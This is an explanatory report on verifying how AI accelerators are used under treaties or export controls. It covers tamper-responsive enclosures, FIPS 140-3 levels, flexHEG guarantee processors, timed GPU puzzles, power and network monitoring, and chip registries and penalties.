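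Tamper resistance determines how long it takes someone to cut into a sealed server. Tamper evidence allows an inspector to see the damage months later. With tamper response, the server erases its key at the time of the attack, if possible before the attacker reaches it. Response requires tamper detection, which senses the attempt, and *Toward Autonomous Physical Security Defenses Using Machine Learning* treats detection as a separate function.

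*Technical Options* argues that tamper evidence is enough to verify what chips have done, at least for an operator that wants to appear compliant. Enforcing a promise about how chips will be used requires tamper response, because if an operator decided to leave a treaty, its chips would have to disable themselves before it could remove their restrictions.

If a chip detects tampering, it can protect the evidence by erasing its signing key. It can then still compute but can no longer sign evidence. AMD's security monitor for one of its chips can already erase a key held in battery-backed memory, according to AMD's *Physical Security* (2024). To prevent further use, the device has to destroy something the chip needs. *Technical Options* discusses capacitors that would send a damaging voltage through the chip, and antifuses, one-time switches that would permanently change its circuits. Capacitors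 could be added to existing accelerators, while antifuses would have to be part of the chip's design.

### Meshes, enclosures and keys made from imperfections

A designer can detect tampering by embedding a fine conducting track in the walls of an enclosure, folded back and forth to leave no large gaps. A circuit inside measures the track's resistance or capacitance, which changes if someone cuts or drills through it. A battery powers the circuit when the server has no power. Other sensors can detect light, radiation, unusual voltages and sudden temperature changes. If several sensors can each trigger the response, an attacker cannot stop it by disabling one.

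The sensing electronics can be cheap. A prototype published in 2026 uses less than €10 of components to check the electrical fingerprint of a mesh made from ordinary circuit board. It detected every attack its developers tried.

Another approach is to generate the key when it is needed instead of storing it. A physically unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit that measures small manufacturing differences and turns them into a secret number, which serves as the key. If the measurements come from a mesh in the enclosure wall, anyone who damages the wall also destroys the key. This works without a battery. But generating the key may take seconds, while an active sensor can react in milliseconds, so *Technical Options* suggests using both. The key is also vulnerable while the chip is reading it, unless the enclosure keeps probes away from the wires that carry it. Ansari cites a warning that using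 PUFs to identify chips still needs research on security and feasibility.

### FIPS 140-3 as a scale

*Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), better known as FIPS 140-3, is a standard from the US standards agency NIST that provides a four-level scale for these protections. A cryptographic module is a device or program that holds and uses keys. The levels are meant for places ranging from a guarded building to a completely unprotected site. The physical requirements below follow AMD's summary.

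| Level | Physical protection | What it would leave open to a chip's owner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary commercial parts with a standard protective coating | Almost any physical attack |
| 2 | Signs of tampering, and an opaque covering | Attacks that nobody comes to look for |
| 3 | A strong enclosure that erases keys if someone opens a cover or door; numbered seals; protection or testing against abnormal operating conditions | Attacks through parts of the enclosure without sensors |
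| 4 | Detection and response over the whole enclosure; protection against deliberately induced faults | Attacks that the designers and testers did not foresee |

A certificate applies only to the module inside the tested boundary. If a GPU contained a small security processor certified at Level 4, the processor's key would be well protected, but the owner might still interfere with the sensors and counters that supply the readings. Thiergart and colleagues insist that tamper protection must cover the compute cores and memory as well as the root of trust, because they are concerned about unencrypted weights. A verifier needs the same wide boundary to keep the measurements accurate.

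Even a Level 4 rating does not guarantee security. NIST warns that conformance "is not sufficient to ensure that a particular module is secure", and describes the goal as making an attack cost more than the attacker could gain. In April 2025, *Technical Options* counted four devices on sale with a Level 4 rating, from IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken them, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. *Technical Options* judged that a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, but that the cost for each additional device was hard to estimate.

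That marginal cost matters more to a verifier than whether an attack is possible, because protection only has to make tampering more expensive than the alternatives. If a state spent $100 million developing an attack and then $1,000 on each chip, tampering with 10,000 chips would cost $110 million, or $11,000 each, which is less than the price of an H100. If each chip instead took $50,000 of laboratory work, the total would be $600 million, or $60,000 each, and the state would do better to buy unregistered chips and hide them.

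### What Nvidia promises

Nvidia's confidential computing is designed to withstand an attacker who controls the host computer, intercepts traffic between the host and the GPU, installs different firmware or removes the GPU from its server. But Gu and colleagues report that it is not designed to withstand sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe its internal connections or memory. Nvidia also does not guarantee that the system will stay available, so an operator can always stop a chip from answering.

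The exclusion is reasonable for Nvidia's customers. Gu and colleagues point out that modern packaging makes such attacks difficult and likely to ruin the chip, and a cloud company would have little reason to destroy an expensive GPU to spy on one tenant. But an owner that wanted to falsify its own reports could afford to lose some chips.

The host is a further weakness. According to Thiergart and colleagues, memory isolation and code checking on Blackwell GPUs depend on the host processor's confidential mode as well as on the accelerator. Bellemare (2024) concluded that current confidential-computing hardware in general is not secure against physical attacks. The Hacker News reported in 2026 that researchers with physical access had defeated such protections on Intel and AMD server processors with equipment costing less than $200. Signed records that depend on the host processor, such as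 PAL\*M's, have the same weakness.

### The flexHEG designs

In 2025, Petrie and colleagues published proposals for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, which are meant to avoid this dependence on the accelerator maker's security. A guarantee processor, sealed in an enclosure with the accelerator and its memory, would sign statements about the accelerator's work. It could be small and open-source, so a rival state could examine its design without learning Nvidia's secrets. *Technical Options* suggests giving it about half a percent of a Blackwell GPU's computing power, enough to recheck the work of one streaming multiprocessor.

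The state would also have to check what the factory built. A survey by Ilhan and others, which Cankaya and colleagues cite, found that no single check on design or manufacturing is sufficient against a highly capable adversary, and nobody can patch a backdoor in silicon after the chip is in use. *Technical Options* proposes scanning randomly selected chips and comparing them with the published design. Another option is to run the same instructions on three guarantee processors from different makers and accept the majority's answer. A backdoor in one processor could not then produce a false report, though adding processors also gives someone more parts to sabotage.

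The guarantee processor's access to the accelerator depends on where it is installed. If it is plugged into a spare slot, it can read the accelerator's memory, but only through components that a sophisticated owner might tamper with. The flexHEG designers prefer an "interlock", in which all data and instructions must pass through a component that the guarantee processor controls. The interlock records everything that goes in and out, so the accelerator can be treated as a black box. It can also encrypt the outgoing data so that only approved chips can read it.

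An interlock close to the chip has to keep up with enormous amounts of data. *Technical Options* estimates how much computing it would take to encrypt an H100's traffic at different points:

| Connection | Data per second | Computing needed, as a share of the H100's |
|---|---|---|
| Chip to its memory | About 3,000 gigabytes | About 11% |
| NVLink, to nearby GPUs | 900 gigabytes | About 3% |
| PCIe, to the host and network | 128 gigabytes | About 0.5% |

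These figures assume that general-purpose circuits do the encryption, and dedicated ones might need less. Even so, these figures are why the designers would start with the network card, which connects a server to the rest of the cluster and handles up to 100 gigabytes a second. Data-centre companies can already replace this card, and Amazon makes its own. But NVLink traffic does not pass through the network card, so 72 GPUs joined by NVLink in one rack could train a model together without the card recording what they exchanged. The card could sample their memory to fill the gap, but the owner might be able to falsify those readings.

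### Adding protection to old chips or designing new ones

The strongest version, which would also take the longest, would build the guarantee processor into the accelerator. An attacker would then need advanced laboratory tools to separate them.

| Approach | Estimated time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Software on the host, in confidential mode | Shortest | Probably not secure against a sophisticated owner |
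| Firmware updates or added components | 2–4 years, if they fit existing systems easily | Relies on the chip's existing security, or on parts an owner can detach more easily |
| New accelerators with built-in protection | 3.7–7.9 years | Does nothing for existing chips |

The last estimate adds one to four years for changing all the leading designs to 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old ones in frontier AI. If chipmakers began at the end of 2026, the transition would finish between about September 2030 and late 2034. The early date assumes only a year of design work, which seems optimistic because *Technical Options* cites reports that Nvidia needs about three years for a major change.

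The flexHEG designers wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, but by their own figures, work on new chips would have taken until about the beginning of 2029 even if it had started in April 2025. Added components could still arrive sooner. For a project costing $10–100 million, *Technical Options* estimates 2–10 person-years to adapt existing tamper-evident methods to accelerators, and 10–40 to design an open guarantee processor. Persuading Nvidia and the data-centre companies to install the result is a much bigger task than the engineering. Firmware changes need the maker's signature, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that a customer has to influence a chip's design early, because security features take years to develop.

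### Enclosures for AI servers

At least one company, TamperSec, is working on enclosures specifically for AI hardware. In a recruitment post, jonathan h says its product prevents tiny modifications to AI chips, including those meant to disable on-chip governance mechanisms. This is the company's own account, and independent specialists would have to try to break such an enclosure before a regulator relied on it, as *Technical Options* recommends.

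Protecting a whole server also has a precedent. HashiCorp's *Private Machines* describes the ENFORCER SRX1 as the first cloud-ready server certified at Level 4 of FIPS 140-2, the previous version of the standard. Accelerators are harder to enclose because they produce so much heat. A B200 can give off 1,200 watts, so eight in one server can produce 9.6 kilowatts before counting the other parts.

A small enclosure could fit between the chip and its cooling plate, but it would have to be very thin and conduct heat well. A larger one could also contain the cooling plate, but would then need openings for air or liquid. *Technical Options* suggests filling air openings with metal-coated foam so that probes have no straight path through. For liquid cooling, the coolant could circulate in a closed loop inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop at the wall, so no pipe from outside would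 have to run directly to the chip.

Larger enclosures are easier to design because they don't have to fit a particular chip. But they give an attacker more surface to search for flaws, and one successful attack exposes more GPUs. Encryption between chips makes small enclosures more practical, since data can leave each one safely. According to VentureBeat, Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks encrypt every connection between their chips.

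### Repairs, false triggers and cost

Repairs are a strong argument against large enclosures. Cankaya and colleagues cite Meta's training of Llama 3, which had 419 interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s. That rate is equivalent to about 0.17 interruptions a year per GPU, 1.4 for a sealed group of eight, and 12 for a group of 72. A restart would fix many of these interruptions. But if one in ten required someone to open the enclosure, an operator with 10,000 GPUs would have to arrange about 170 openings a year, and each would be an opportunity to tamper.

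An inspector could be present whenever the sealed unit is opened, or the operator could return the unit to a trusted workshop. The manufacturer could also include spare GPUs, so that the unit would keep working after a few failures. According to *Technical Options*, this would probably be easier in Nvidia's racks, where switches connect all the GPUs, than in Google's grids of chips, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between others.

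A false trigger could be much more expensive than a repair. Suppose an operator has 1,250 sealed servers, each with eight $30,000 GPUs, and 1% of the servers trigger falsely each year. If the response destroys the GPUs, the operator loses about 100 a year, worth $3 million. If the response only erases keys, an inspector could examine the servers and load new keys. A verifier that only wants evidence and doesn't need to switch chips off should therefore choose erasure.

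False triggers also let a dishonest operator blame an erased key on a faulty sensor. *Technical Options* suggests that each chip send frequent "all OK" signals, so that the verifier can investigate quickly when they stop. Petrie and colleagues would keep the tamper-response circuit completely separate from the guarantee processor. Otherwise, a hacker or hostile government might trigger the circuit remotely and destroy a whole data centre.

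*Technical Options* gives a rough guess that developers would tolerate a cost increase of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% to satisfy a regulation and 20% with strong political support. For a $30,000 accelerator, 5% is $1,500, which has to pay for the guarantee processor, the enclosure and any extra cooling. Across four million accelerators, that is $6 billion.

### Relying on inspections

Weaker protection could be enough if the chips are inspected regularly. An enclosure that a laboratory can open in a month may be good enough if an inspector will probably notice the damage. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would combine tamper-proof cameras, on-chip mechanisms and on-site inspectors. It cites as a precedent the more than 23,000 seals installed at nuclear facilities. If some chips still could not be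 verified adequately, the operator would have to switch them off, and inspectors or approved devices would check that they stayed off.

*Technical Options* notes reports that people have defeated some Cold War seals. But opening and resealing thousands of servers under constant camera surveillance would be much harder than doing it once in a laboratory. Thiergart and colleagues recommend inspecting critical hardware before its first use and periodically afterwards with X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests, which might find changes that a visual check would miss.

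Suppose an operator has tampered with 5% of its 10,000 chips. An inspector who examines 60 at random and always recognises tampering has a 95% chance of finding at least one case. If the inspector recognises tampering only half the time, the chance falls to 78%, and the inspector must examine 120 chips to bring it back to 95%. Modest tamper evidence and a few days of inspection could therefore expose tampering on this scale.

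Random inspection is much less effective if the operator needs to alter only a few devices. Two large groups of chips could exchange their training updates through as few as two altered chips in each. If four chips among 10,000 were altered, an inspector who examined 60 at random would have only a 2% chance of finding one. Inspectors would have to concentrate on the devices that connect groups, and those devices would need the strongest protection.

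Inspections also depend on access, which a state may refuse at its most sensitive sites. The draft treaty would let such sites give foreign inspectors less physical access in exchange for more automated checks. At the sites where a state has the most to hide, verification would therefore depend more on the chips themselves, and the verifier would need something close to Level 4 protection around the whole accelerator.

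## Checking a chip's reports against outside measurements

Today's accelerators lack that level of protection, so a verifier may want evidence that holds up even if the operator has compromised the chip. The verifier can send the chip a puzzle from a distance and time the answer. Inside the building, it can measure the electricity the chips use and record the data going in and out. This evidence can expose a false report, but it usually contains less detail about a chip's work than an honest report, so a verifier would do best to use both.

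### Timed puzzles

Monfared and colleagues, who trust neither the host nor the GPU, have the verifier send the GPU a puzzle and time the answer. If another program is using the same part of the chip, the answer arrives late. They built four puzzles for different parts of the chip:

| Puzzle | What the GPU has to do | What it needs | GPU tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash search | Try inputs until one has a hash below a target value | General-purpose cores and memory | T4 |
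| Sequential delay | Square a large number repeatedly, starting each time from the last result | General-purpose cores | T4 |
| Matrix multiplication | Multiply large matrices | Tensor cores | H100 |
| Memory residency | Hash a large block of data stored in the GPU's memory | Space in memory | H100 |

Checking an answer takes much less work than finding it. For the hash search, the verifier calculates a single hash. For the matrix puzzle, it multiplies the claimed product and the original matrices by the same random numbers and compares the results. Multiplying two matrices with 32,768 rows and columns takes about 7 × 10¹³ operations, while five of these checks take about 3 × 10¹⁰. A wrong answer has at most a 3% chance of passing all five.

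The time a hash search takes depends on luck and follows an exponential distribution, in which the standard deviation equals the average. The average of 100 searches is therefore uncertain by about 10%, so a verifier would need several hundred searches to detect a small slowdown. The sequential puzzle's time is much more predictable because the number of squarings is fixed.

Monfared and colleagues then ran language models on the same GPUs. On the T4, a model with 7 billion weights slowed the hash search more than one with 1.1 billion. Larger models also caused longer delays in the matrix puzzle on the H100. But the models were doing inference, so these tests don't show whether training would slow the answers in a recognisable way. A late answer is a sign that something else is running, but the verifier would need other evidence to identify it.

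In the memory puzzle, the verifier fills 60 gigabytes of the H100's memory with random data and sends a nonce after a random wait of up to two minutes. The GPU has to hash the data together with the nonce. If the operator has moved the data to the host's memory to make room for a model, the GPU must fetch it over the slower PCIe connection. In the tests, this added more than 350 milliseconds, which is long enough to measure over the internet. When the researchers ran a model with 72 billion weights, part of the random data no longer fitted on the GPU, and the answers were late.

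The first three puzzles have to run continuously to show that a chip remains free, and in ten-minute tests they increased power draw and slowed an honest user's language model. The fourth, the memory puzzle, had almost no effect on power draw or speed, but it permanently occupies 60 of the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory. Few operators would accept that on a working chip, so the puzzle would be more practical for chips that an operator has promised to leave idle.

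An operator could also get the answer from a spare GPU. Small rounding errors reveal which model of GPU did a calculation, but two H100s make the same errors. Monfared and colleagues accept that an operator may forward a puzzle to an identical chip. A prompt answer therefore shows that some H100 was free, but not necessarily the registered one. A regulator could challenge all 10,000 registered chips at once, so that the operator would need 10,000 free chips to answer, but some of those could still be unregistered spares.

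Monfared and colleagues describe their measurements as indicators of use rather than proof. They did not set thresholds or measure how often the puzzles would miss hidden work or raise a false alarm, so a regulator could not yet base an accusation on a late answer.

### Measuring a chip's current from outside

A chip's own power reading passes through software that the operator controls. Gargiulo and Kulp bypassed that software by clamping a Rogowski coil, a loop that senses changes in electrical current, around the supply cables of an Nvidia H200. In an inspection, the verifier would own the coil and the recorder, so the operator could change the reading only by changing what the chip runs or tampering with the equipment.

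Researchers recorded 930 five-second traces of 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs, and built a classifier to sort them into training, inference and non-AI work. It was right 97% of the time for models it had not been trained on, compared with 55% for always guessing the most common category. The clearest sign of training was the brief dip in current during the optimizer update.

Gargiulo and Kulp took ten million samples a second, but far fewer would do. At about 38,000 a second, accuracy was still around 95%.

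They also recorded 680 traces of training disguised in four ways, and tested the classifier on each disguise after building it with examples of the other three. It detected at least 99% of the training for three of the disguises, but only 48–88%, depending on the model, when light fine-tuning was hidden among long periods of inference. In that disguise, the optimizer update appears as a dip that takes up only about 1% of the trace, or 50 milliseconds. Adding a rule that looks for this dip raised detection to at least 98%. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* detected only 43% of a similar disguise using on-chip counters, which provided one reading a second and would usually miss such a short dip.

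All these traces came from one GPU. Kimpson's later tests suggest that the same classifiers may not work well on a different operator's jobs. One classifier labelled all ordinary prompt reading as training.

### Comparing a chip with its declared work

Kimpson tried a method that needs no examples of forbidden work. The operator declares what a chip will do, and the verifier records the chip's electric current during that work. From then on, the verifier looks for anything that differs from the recordings.

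The test used the same model of GPU, an H200, and 23.4 hours of recordings. The declared activities were reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle. Kimpson divided the recordings into five-second windows and used some of them to fit a model of normal activity, which scores how unusual each new window is. Kimpson then set the alarm threshold so that 5% of the declared windows in a second set of recordings scored above it. The monitor raises an alarm when three out of five successive windows score above the threshold.

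This approach flagged at least 99.9% of training windows, including those in which the training was disguised in five ways. On the test day, Kimpson hid 188 complete episodes of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, in ordinary inference. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds.

It raised only one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for most of that time. The half hour of inference is too short to rule out as many as six false alarms an hour, which would be far too many for a data centre with thousands of chips.

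Kimpson's most useful finding concerns what happens when the recordings of declared work are wrong:

| Recordings | What the monitor did | Would the verifier notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Detected all 188 episodes | No failure to notice |
| Idle time and prompt reading missing from both sets | Was in alarm for 99.97% of idle time | Yes |
| Idle time and prompt reading missing from the fitted model, but idle time used to set the threshold | Missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms | No |

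In the second row, the monitor was built without data from idle chips, so it flags idle time as highly unusual. The verifier sees the alarms and knows that something is wrong. In the third row, the model also scores idle time as unusual, but the threshold rises until idle time no longer triggers an alarm. The higher threshold also lets hidden training through, and the verifier can't tell that the monitor has failed because it raises no more alarms than a working one.

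An operator could deliberately cause a silent failure by training while the verifier makes its recordings. Adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes used to set the threshold completely hid one disguised run, in which training and inference shared the GPU as two separate programs.

A verifier can test the monitor by having the chip do some training that both sides know about. This would expose the failure in the third row, where the monitor flagged only 0.17% of open training, compared with 100% when it worked properly. But it would not expose the 90 seconds of added training, because with that threshold the monitor still flagged more than 99% of open training while missing all of the disguised run. The test therefore has to include training that resembles inference as closely as the disguises the verifier is worried about.

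The recordings also have to cover several days. In a rough check, when the recordings were short and came from a single day, the monitor flagged 29% of the same kind of inference on other days. Inspectors would have to be present throughout to make sure the operator did nothing else with the chip.

An alarm means only that the work was undeclared. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time when the chip ran non-AI programs, and it also flagged a program that calculated training updates and then discarded them. Such alarms may be acceptable if an agreement requires operators to declare everything, but they would be harder to handle for a cloud company whose customers change their programs every day. Kimpson tested only one language model, with 168 million weights, on one GPU, so we don't know how many recordings a large company would need.

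### One meter for the whole building

Putting a probe on each of 10,000 GPUs would generate 345 terabytes of data a day at Kimpson's sampling rate of about 200,000 two-byte samples a second. The verifier would have to analyse the data on site and keep only the results.

Kimpson and colleagues studied a cheaper option, a single power meter on the building's supply. A meter that takes at least two readings a second can detect the regular cycle of a large training run. The cycle's timing drifts as slow or overheated chips delay the others, so they used a method that tracks a gradually changing frequency. In simulated data, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training, with a 1% false-alarm rate.

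They tried eight disguises, and only one defeated the method. It varied the amount of work in each training step until no steady cycle remained, and this hid the training in up to 73% of five-minute periods. Over a full day, the meter still caught at least 87% of these runs. In small experiments, a model trained with this disguise also needed 93–267% more computing to reach the same quality. At that rate, a company with enough chips to finish a normal run in 90 days would need about 174 to 330 days.

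These results still need a test in a real data centre, where other equipment with a similar cycle could cause false alarms.

### A mismatch that exposes a false report

The simplest use of an outside meter is to check the power readings that chips report. Suppose a server has eight H100s, and each sends signed reports that it draws an average of 300 watts, for a total of 2.4 kilowatts. The operator has tampered with the current sensors, so the signatures are valid but the readings are false. When inspectors installed a meter on the server's power cable, they established that everything except the GPUs uses at most 2.5 kilowatts. If the reports were true, the server could draw no more than 4.9 kilowatts.

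The meter shows an average of 7.3 kilowatts. At least 2.4 kilowatts is unaccounted for, enough for the GPUs to have been drawing 600 watts each. Either the readings are false or somebody has connected other equipment to the cable, and both would justify an inspection. The mismatch doesn't show whether the GPUs were training, because a busy inference server could also use that much power.

A meter for the whole building would probably miss this. If 1,250 such servers drew 9 megawatts and the verifier could predict the total to within 2%, the uncertainty would be 180 kilowatts. The operator could falsify the readings of about 75 servers, or 600 GPUs, without exceeding that margin. To check individual servers, the verifier needs meters close to them.

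Comparing the timing of changes in power, as well as the average, makes the check stricter. An operator that had extracted a chip's key could sign any readings it liked, but those readings would have to rise and fall with the measured power. Replaying yesterday's readings would not work, even if their average was right.

### Matching readings and a false claim

A chip's power readings can match an outside meter exactly even when the operator's claim about the chip's work is false. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) explain in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that the energy a chip uses for each operation depends on the number format, the values it multiplies, the voltage and how far the data has to travel. An operator can exploit these differences to do the declared work with less energy and use the energy saved for hidden work.

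Suppose an operator declares that an A100 did 10¹⁹ operations in a day, using 16-bit numbers. The verifier knows that each such operation takes between 0.8 and 1.2 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and that the chip uses another 8.6 megajoules a day regardless of its work. Hidden work with 8-bit numbers takes 0.4 picojoules per operation. These energy figures are invented for the example.

| | Honest operator | Cheating operator |
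|---|---|---|
| Declared operations | 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁹ |
| Energy for declared operations | 12 megajoules | 8 megajoules |
| Hidden operations | 0 | 10¹⁹ |
| Energy for hidden operations | 0 | 4 megajoules |
| Other energy | 8.6 megajoules | 8.6 megajoules |
| Average power | 239 watts | 239 watts |

The chip truthfully reports 239 watts, and the meter confirms it. But the cheating operator has done twice as many operations as it declared. In general, the energy limit on hidden work is:

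hidden operations ≤ [(*r*(high) − *r*(low)) × *C* + Δ*E*] / *r*(hidden)

Here *C* is the number of declared operations, and *r*(high) and *r*(low) are the most and least energy each could use. Δ*E* is the uncertainty about the chip's other energy use, which is zero in the example, and *r*(hidden) is the least energy a hidden operation could use. The hidden work also has to fit into the time left over from the declared work. In the example, the declared work takes 8.9 hours at full speed and the hidden work takes 4.5, so there is plenty of time for both.

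Using measurements on A100s, Kimpson and colleagues calculated that a power meter could fail to rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the most work the chip could have done in the declared format. The figure can exceed 100% because 8-bit operations run twice as fast as 16-bit ones. This is a cautious upper limit that a real operator might not reach, but a schedule designed to match the expected energy still hid at least 41%.

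The limit falls to 5.9% in the most restricted case, in which the verifier can, for example, rerun the declared work at the clock speed and voltage it observed. That is a large improvement, but if the same share applied to 10,000 H100s, an operator could still hide 10²⁵ operations in a little over six months.

Reliable chip counters would help detect extra work that a power reading cannot reveal. In the example, a signed count of tensor-core activity would show about 13.4 hours at full speed instead of the 8.9 needed for the declared work. The meter is still useful because it can expose false power readings.

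### Recording everything that enters and leaves

Cankaya and colleagues propose hashing all of a data centre's traffic and checking random samples, because a hidden job is of little use to an operator that can't get the result out. The equipment sits on the network connection, so it can be added to existing data centres without changing the chips.

Neither side has to trust the other's processors. The verifier's device calculates the hashes, and a passive fibre splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the device sends. The operator calculates the same hashes to check that the device is not also sending company secrets. The operator's device then retransmits the hashes at controlled times, in case the verifier's device was hiding information in the timing or the light signal. A second splitter lets the verifier check that the operator has not changed the hashes.

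Fibre splitters are pieces of glass with no computing parts, so both sides can inspect them. This avoids the much harder task of proving that a complex chip has no backdoor.

The verifier might still try to guess the data behind a hash. If each hash covered a single token of a model's answer, the verifier could hash each of the roughly 200,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary and look for a match. Cankaya and colleagues suggest hashing at least ten tokens together, which leaves too many combinations to try.

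Storing the original data would add little to the cost. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 100,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, would generate at most 1,260 petabytes of data a year. Hard drives to hold this would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. Sending more than one token in each message and compressing the records would considerably reduce the amount of data.

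A bigger problem is data hidden in the answers. If the verifier tolerates small rounding differences in its reruns, an operator could use them to encode about 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, 200,000 GPUs working at full capacity could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Making inference exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage. Faking hardware failures to send a message would leak only about 1,000 bits a day.

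Nobody has built the complete device yet, and the design focuses on data centres that answer customers' questions. Chips in a training run exchange most of their data inside the building, so the verifier would have to treat the whole cluster as one unit or record its much faster internal connections.

### Checking the records without a mutually trusted chip

Somebody must also examine the recorded data without exposing the operator's secrets. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, Cankaya proposes doing this in a sealed area inside the operator's data centre. The area would hold at least three small groups of computers from different suppliers, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. All the groups would examine the same data, and nothing would leave the area unless their results agreed.

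The verifier does not have to trust the accelerator that reruns a job. A small, simple computer gives the accelerator the inputs but keeps the declared result secret, so the accelerator has to do the calculation rather than copy the answer.

Cankaya would add memory tests like those of Monfared and colleagues. The verifier could establish that a server had no room for hidden data by filling its memory and disks with random data and then asking for parts of it. The verifier would have to make sure the server wasn't fetching the answers from another machine, and Cankaya knows of no demonstration that timing over a data-centre network can distinguish one server's memory from another's.

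Cankaya argues that researchers should largely give up on making complex chips that two rival states can both trust. Nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build mutually trusted electronics and succeeded only with very simple devices. That record is a strong argument against relying entirely on something like a flexHEG guarantee processor. But many parts of Cankaya's alternative still need engineering and adversarial testing, and Cankaya asks specialists to point out mistakes in the draft. The alternative may be quicker to deploy because it uses existing components, though the goal of weeks or months seems optimistic for equipment that two hostile governments have to inspect and install together.

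### What outside measurements cost

| Evidence | What the verifier relies on | What it can reveal | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed chip readings | The chip's key, sensors and firmware, and its maker | Detailed activity of an identified chip | New chip features and tamper protection |
| Timed puzzles | Its own clock, and no spare GPU answering | Whether a GPU of that model is free | Computing time, or most of the GPU's memory |
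| A current probe on each GPU | The probe and, for Kimpson's method, honest recordings | Training or undeclared work on one GPU | Thousands of probes and access to the servers |
| A power meter for the building | The meter, and no other power supply | Large training runs and large mismatches in energy | A few meters and access to the site |
| Network recording | Its own processors, and no other way for data to leave | Whether the data leaving matches declared work | Recorders, storage, reruns and a guarded site |

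All the outside methods except timed puzzles require physical access. Gargiulo and Kulp expect a regulator would probably have to monitor their probes continuously on site. Otherwise, an operator could move a probe to the cable of a GPU doing permitted work, or supply power by another route.

Network recording requires even closer supervision because a single unmonitored connection could defeat it. Cankaya's design calls for continuous checks on who enters the building and which machines they touch, and for sensors that detect radio and sound signals. Power lines can also carry hidden data, so they would need filters. The operator also has security worries, since foreign inspectors would work near its most valuable models.

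Cankaya wants the added equipment to cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For 100,000 GPUs at $30,000 each, these limits are $300 million and $30 million. Such sums might be acceptable under a treaty between the United States and China that covered a few hundred large sites. A US agency enforcing export controls would find it much harder to put guards and meters in every foreign data centre that buys a few racks of chips. It would usually have to rely on the chips' own reports and send inspectors when those reports looked suspicious.

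## Who must report, who sees the reports and what a missing report means

An agency that relies on chips' own reports must decide what to do when a chip stops reporting. Most chips that stop will have broken down, lost their network connection or changed owner. A few may be being smuggled to China, and the smugglers will give whichever innocent explanation is hardest to check.

### Why silence is ambiguous

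| Why a chip is silent | What the verifier sees | What could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| It has broken | One chip or server stops while its neighbours carry on | The faulty part itself |
| Its site is offline for security | No chip at the site ever replies over the internet | Signed reports on a disk, or a visit |
| The owner has sold or moved it | Reports stop, then perhaps resume elsewhere | A transfer record from both owners |
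| Someone is hiding it | Any of the above | An inspection that fails to find it |

A company may have good reasons to keep its chips off the internet. It could still carry nonces in and signed reports out on a disk, but without a timed reply, the reports would show only that the chips were working, not where they were.

Suppose a verifier monitors 10,000 chips, and in one month 200 of them stop reporting for innocent reasons and another ten stop because smugglers removed them. A verifier that treated every chip that stopped reporting as a violation would be wrong in 200 of 210 cases, or about 95% of the time.

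Now suppose operators have two weeks to give evidence of why a chip has not reported, and honest operators manage this for 95% of their non-reporting chips. That leaves ten honest cases and ten smuggled chips unexplained, so half of these are violations. If the smugglers can forge good evidence for five of their ten chips, the share falls to a third. A missing report is therefore useful evidence of a violation only if honest operators can explain it much more easily than dishonest ones.

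### What turns silence into evidence

The verifier first needs a registry of the chips that should be reporting. The registry would naturally start at the factory, because Nvidia already issues a certificate for each chip's key. It would add each chip's owner, site and status, and the owner would have to record every sale, move, repair and disposal.

A registry of this kind allows the verifier to calculate how many chips are missing. If a maker has certified 1,000,000 chips, and the registry lists 930,000 that report, 25,000 in transit or storage, 15,000 under repair and 10,000 that inspectors have seen destroyed, then 20,000 are missing. The verifier can work this out without knowing where any of them are. The calculation works only for makers that disclose their production figures, and it doesn't cover chips from makers outside the system.

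Deadlines determine how long a chip can go without reporting before its owner has to explain. A one-day deadline would require explanations for many routine repairs, while a longer one gives a dishonest operator more time to use chips undetected. If 3,000 H100s stopped reporting and the verifier waited 30 days, the chips could do about 3.1 × 10²⁴ operations at 40% of full speed, almost a third of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. New chips also need a deadline for their first report, because a smuggler may divert them before anyone installs them.

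Inspectors then have to visit, at short notice, the sites where reports are missing without explanation, and they need the right to search for the missing chips. They should identify any chip they find by asking it to sign a nonce instead of relying on its label.

Penalties have to leave the buyer worse off for failing to report than for reporting honestly. A fine may not achieve this, because the buyer may no longer exist. Erich Grunewald of IAPS told Transformer that smuggling usually involves a shell company or distributor in a third country, and the shell companies then disappear. One solution would be a deposit that the buyer pays at purchase and loses if a chip fails to report and the buyer doesn't explain why. Suppose a smuggler makes $15,000 on each chip and has a 40% chance of being caught and losing that profit. A fine would have to exceed $22,500 per chip to remove the expected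 gain, and somebody would have to collect it. A deposit of just over $15,000 per chip would remove the gain even if nobody found the smuggler.

### The Chip Security Act

The United States is close to putting some of these elements into law. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee announced its approval of the bill on 26 March 2026 in *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), and The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025) gives the vote as 42 to 0.

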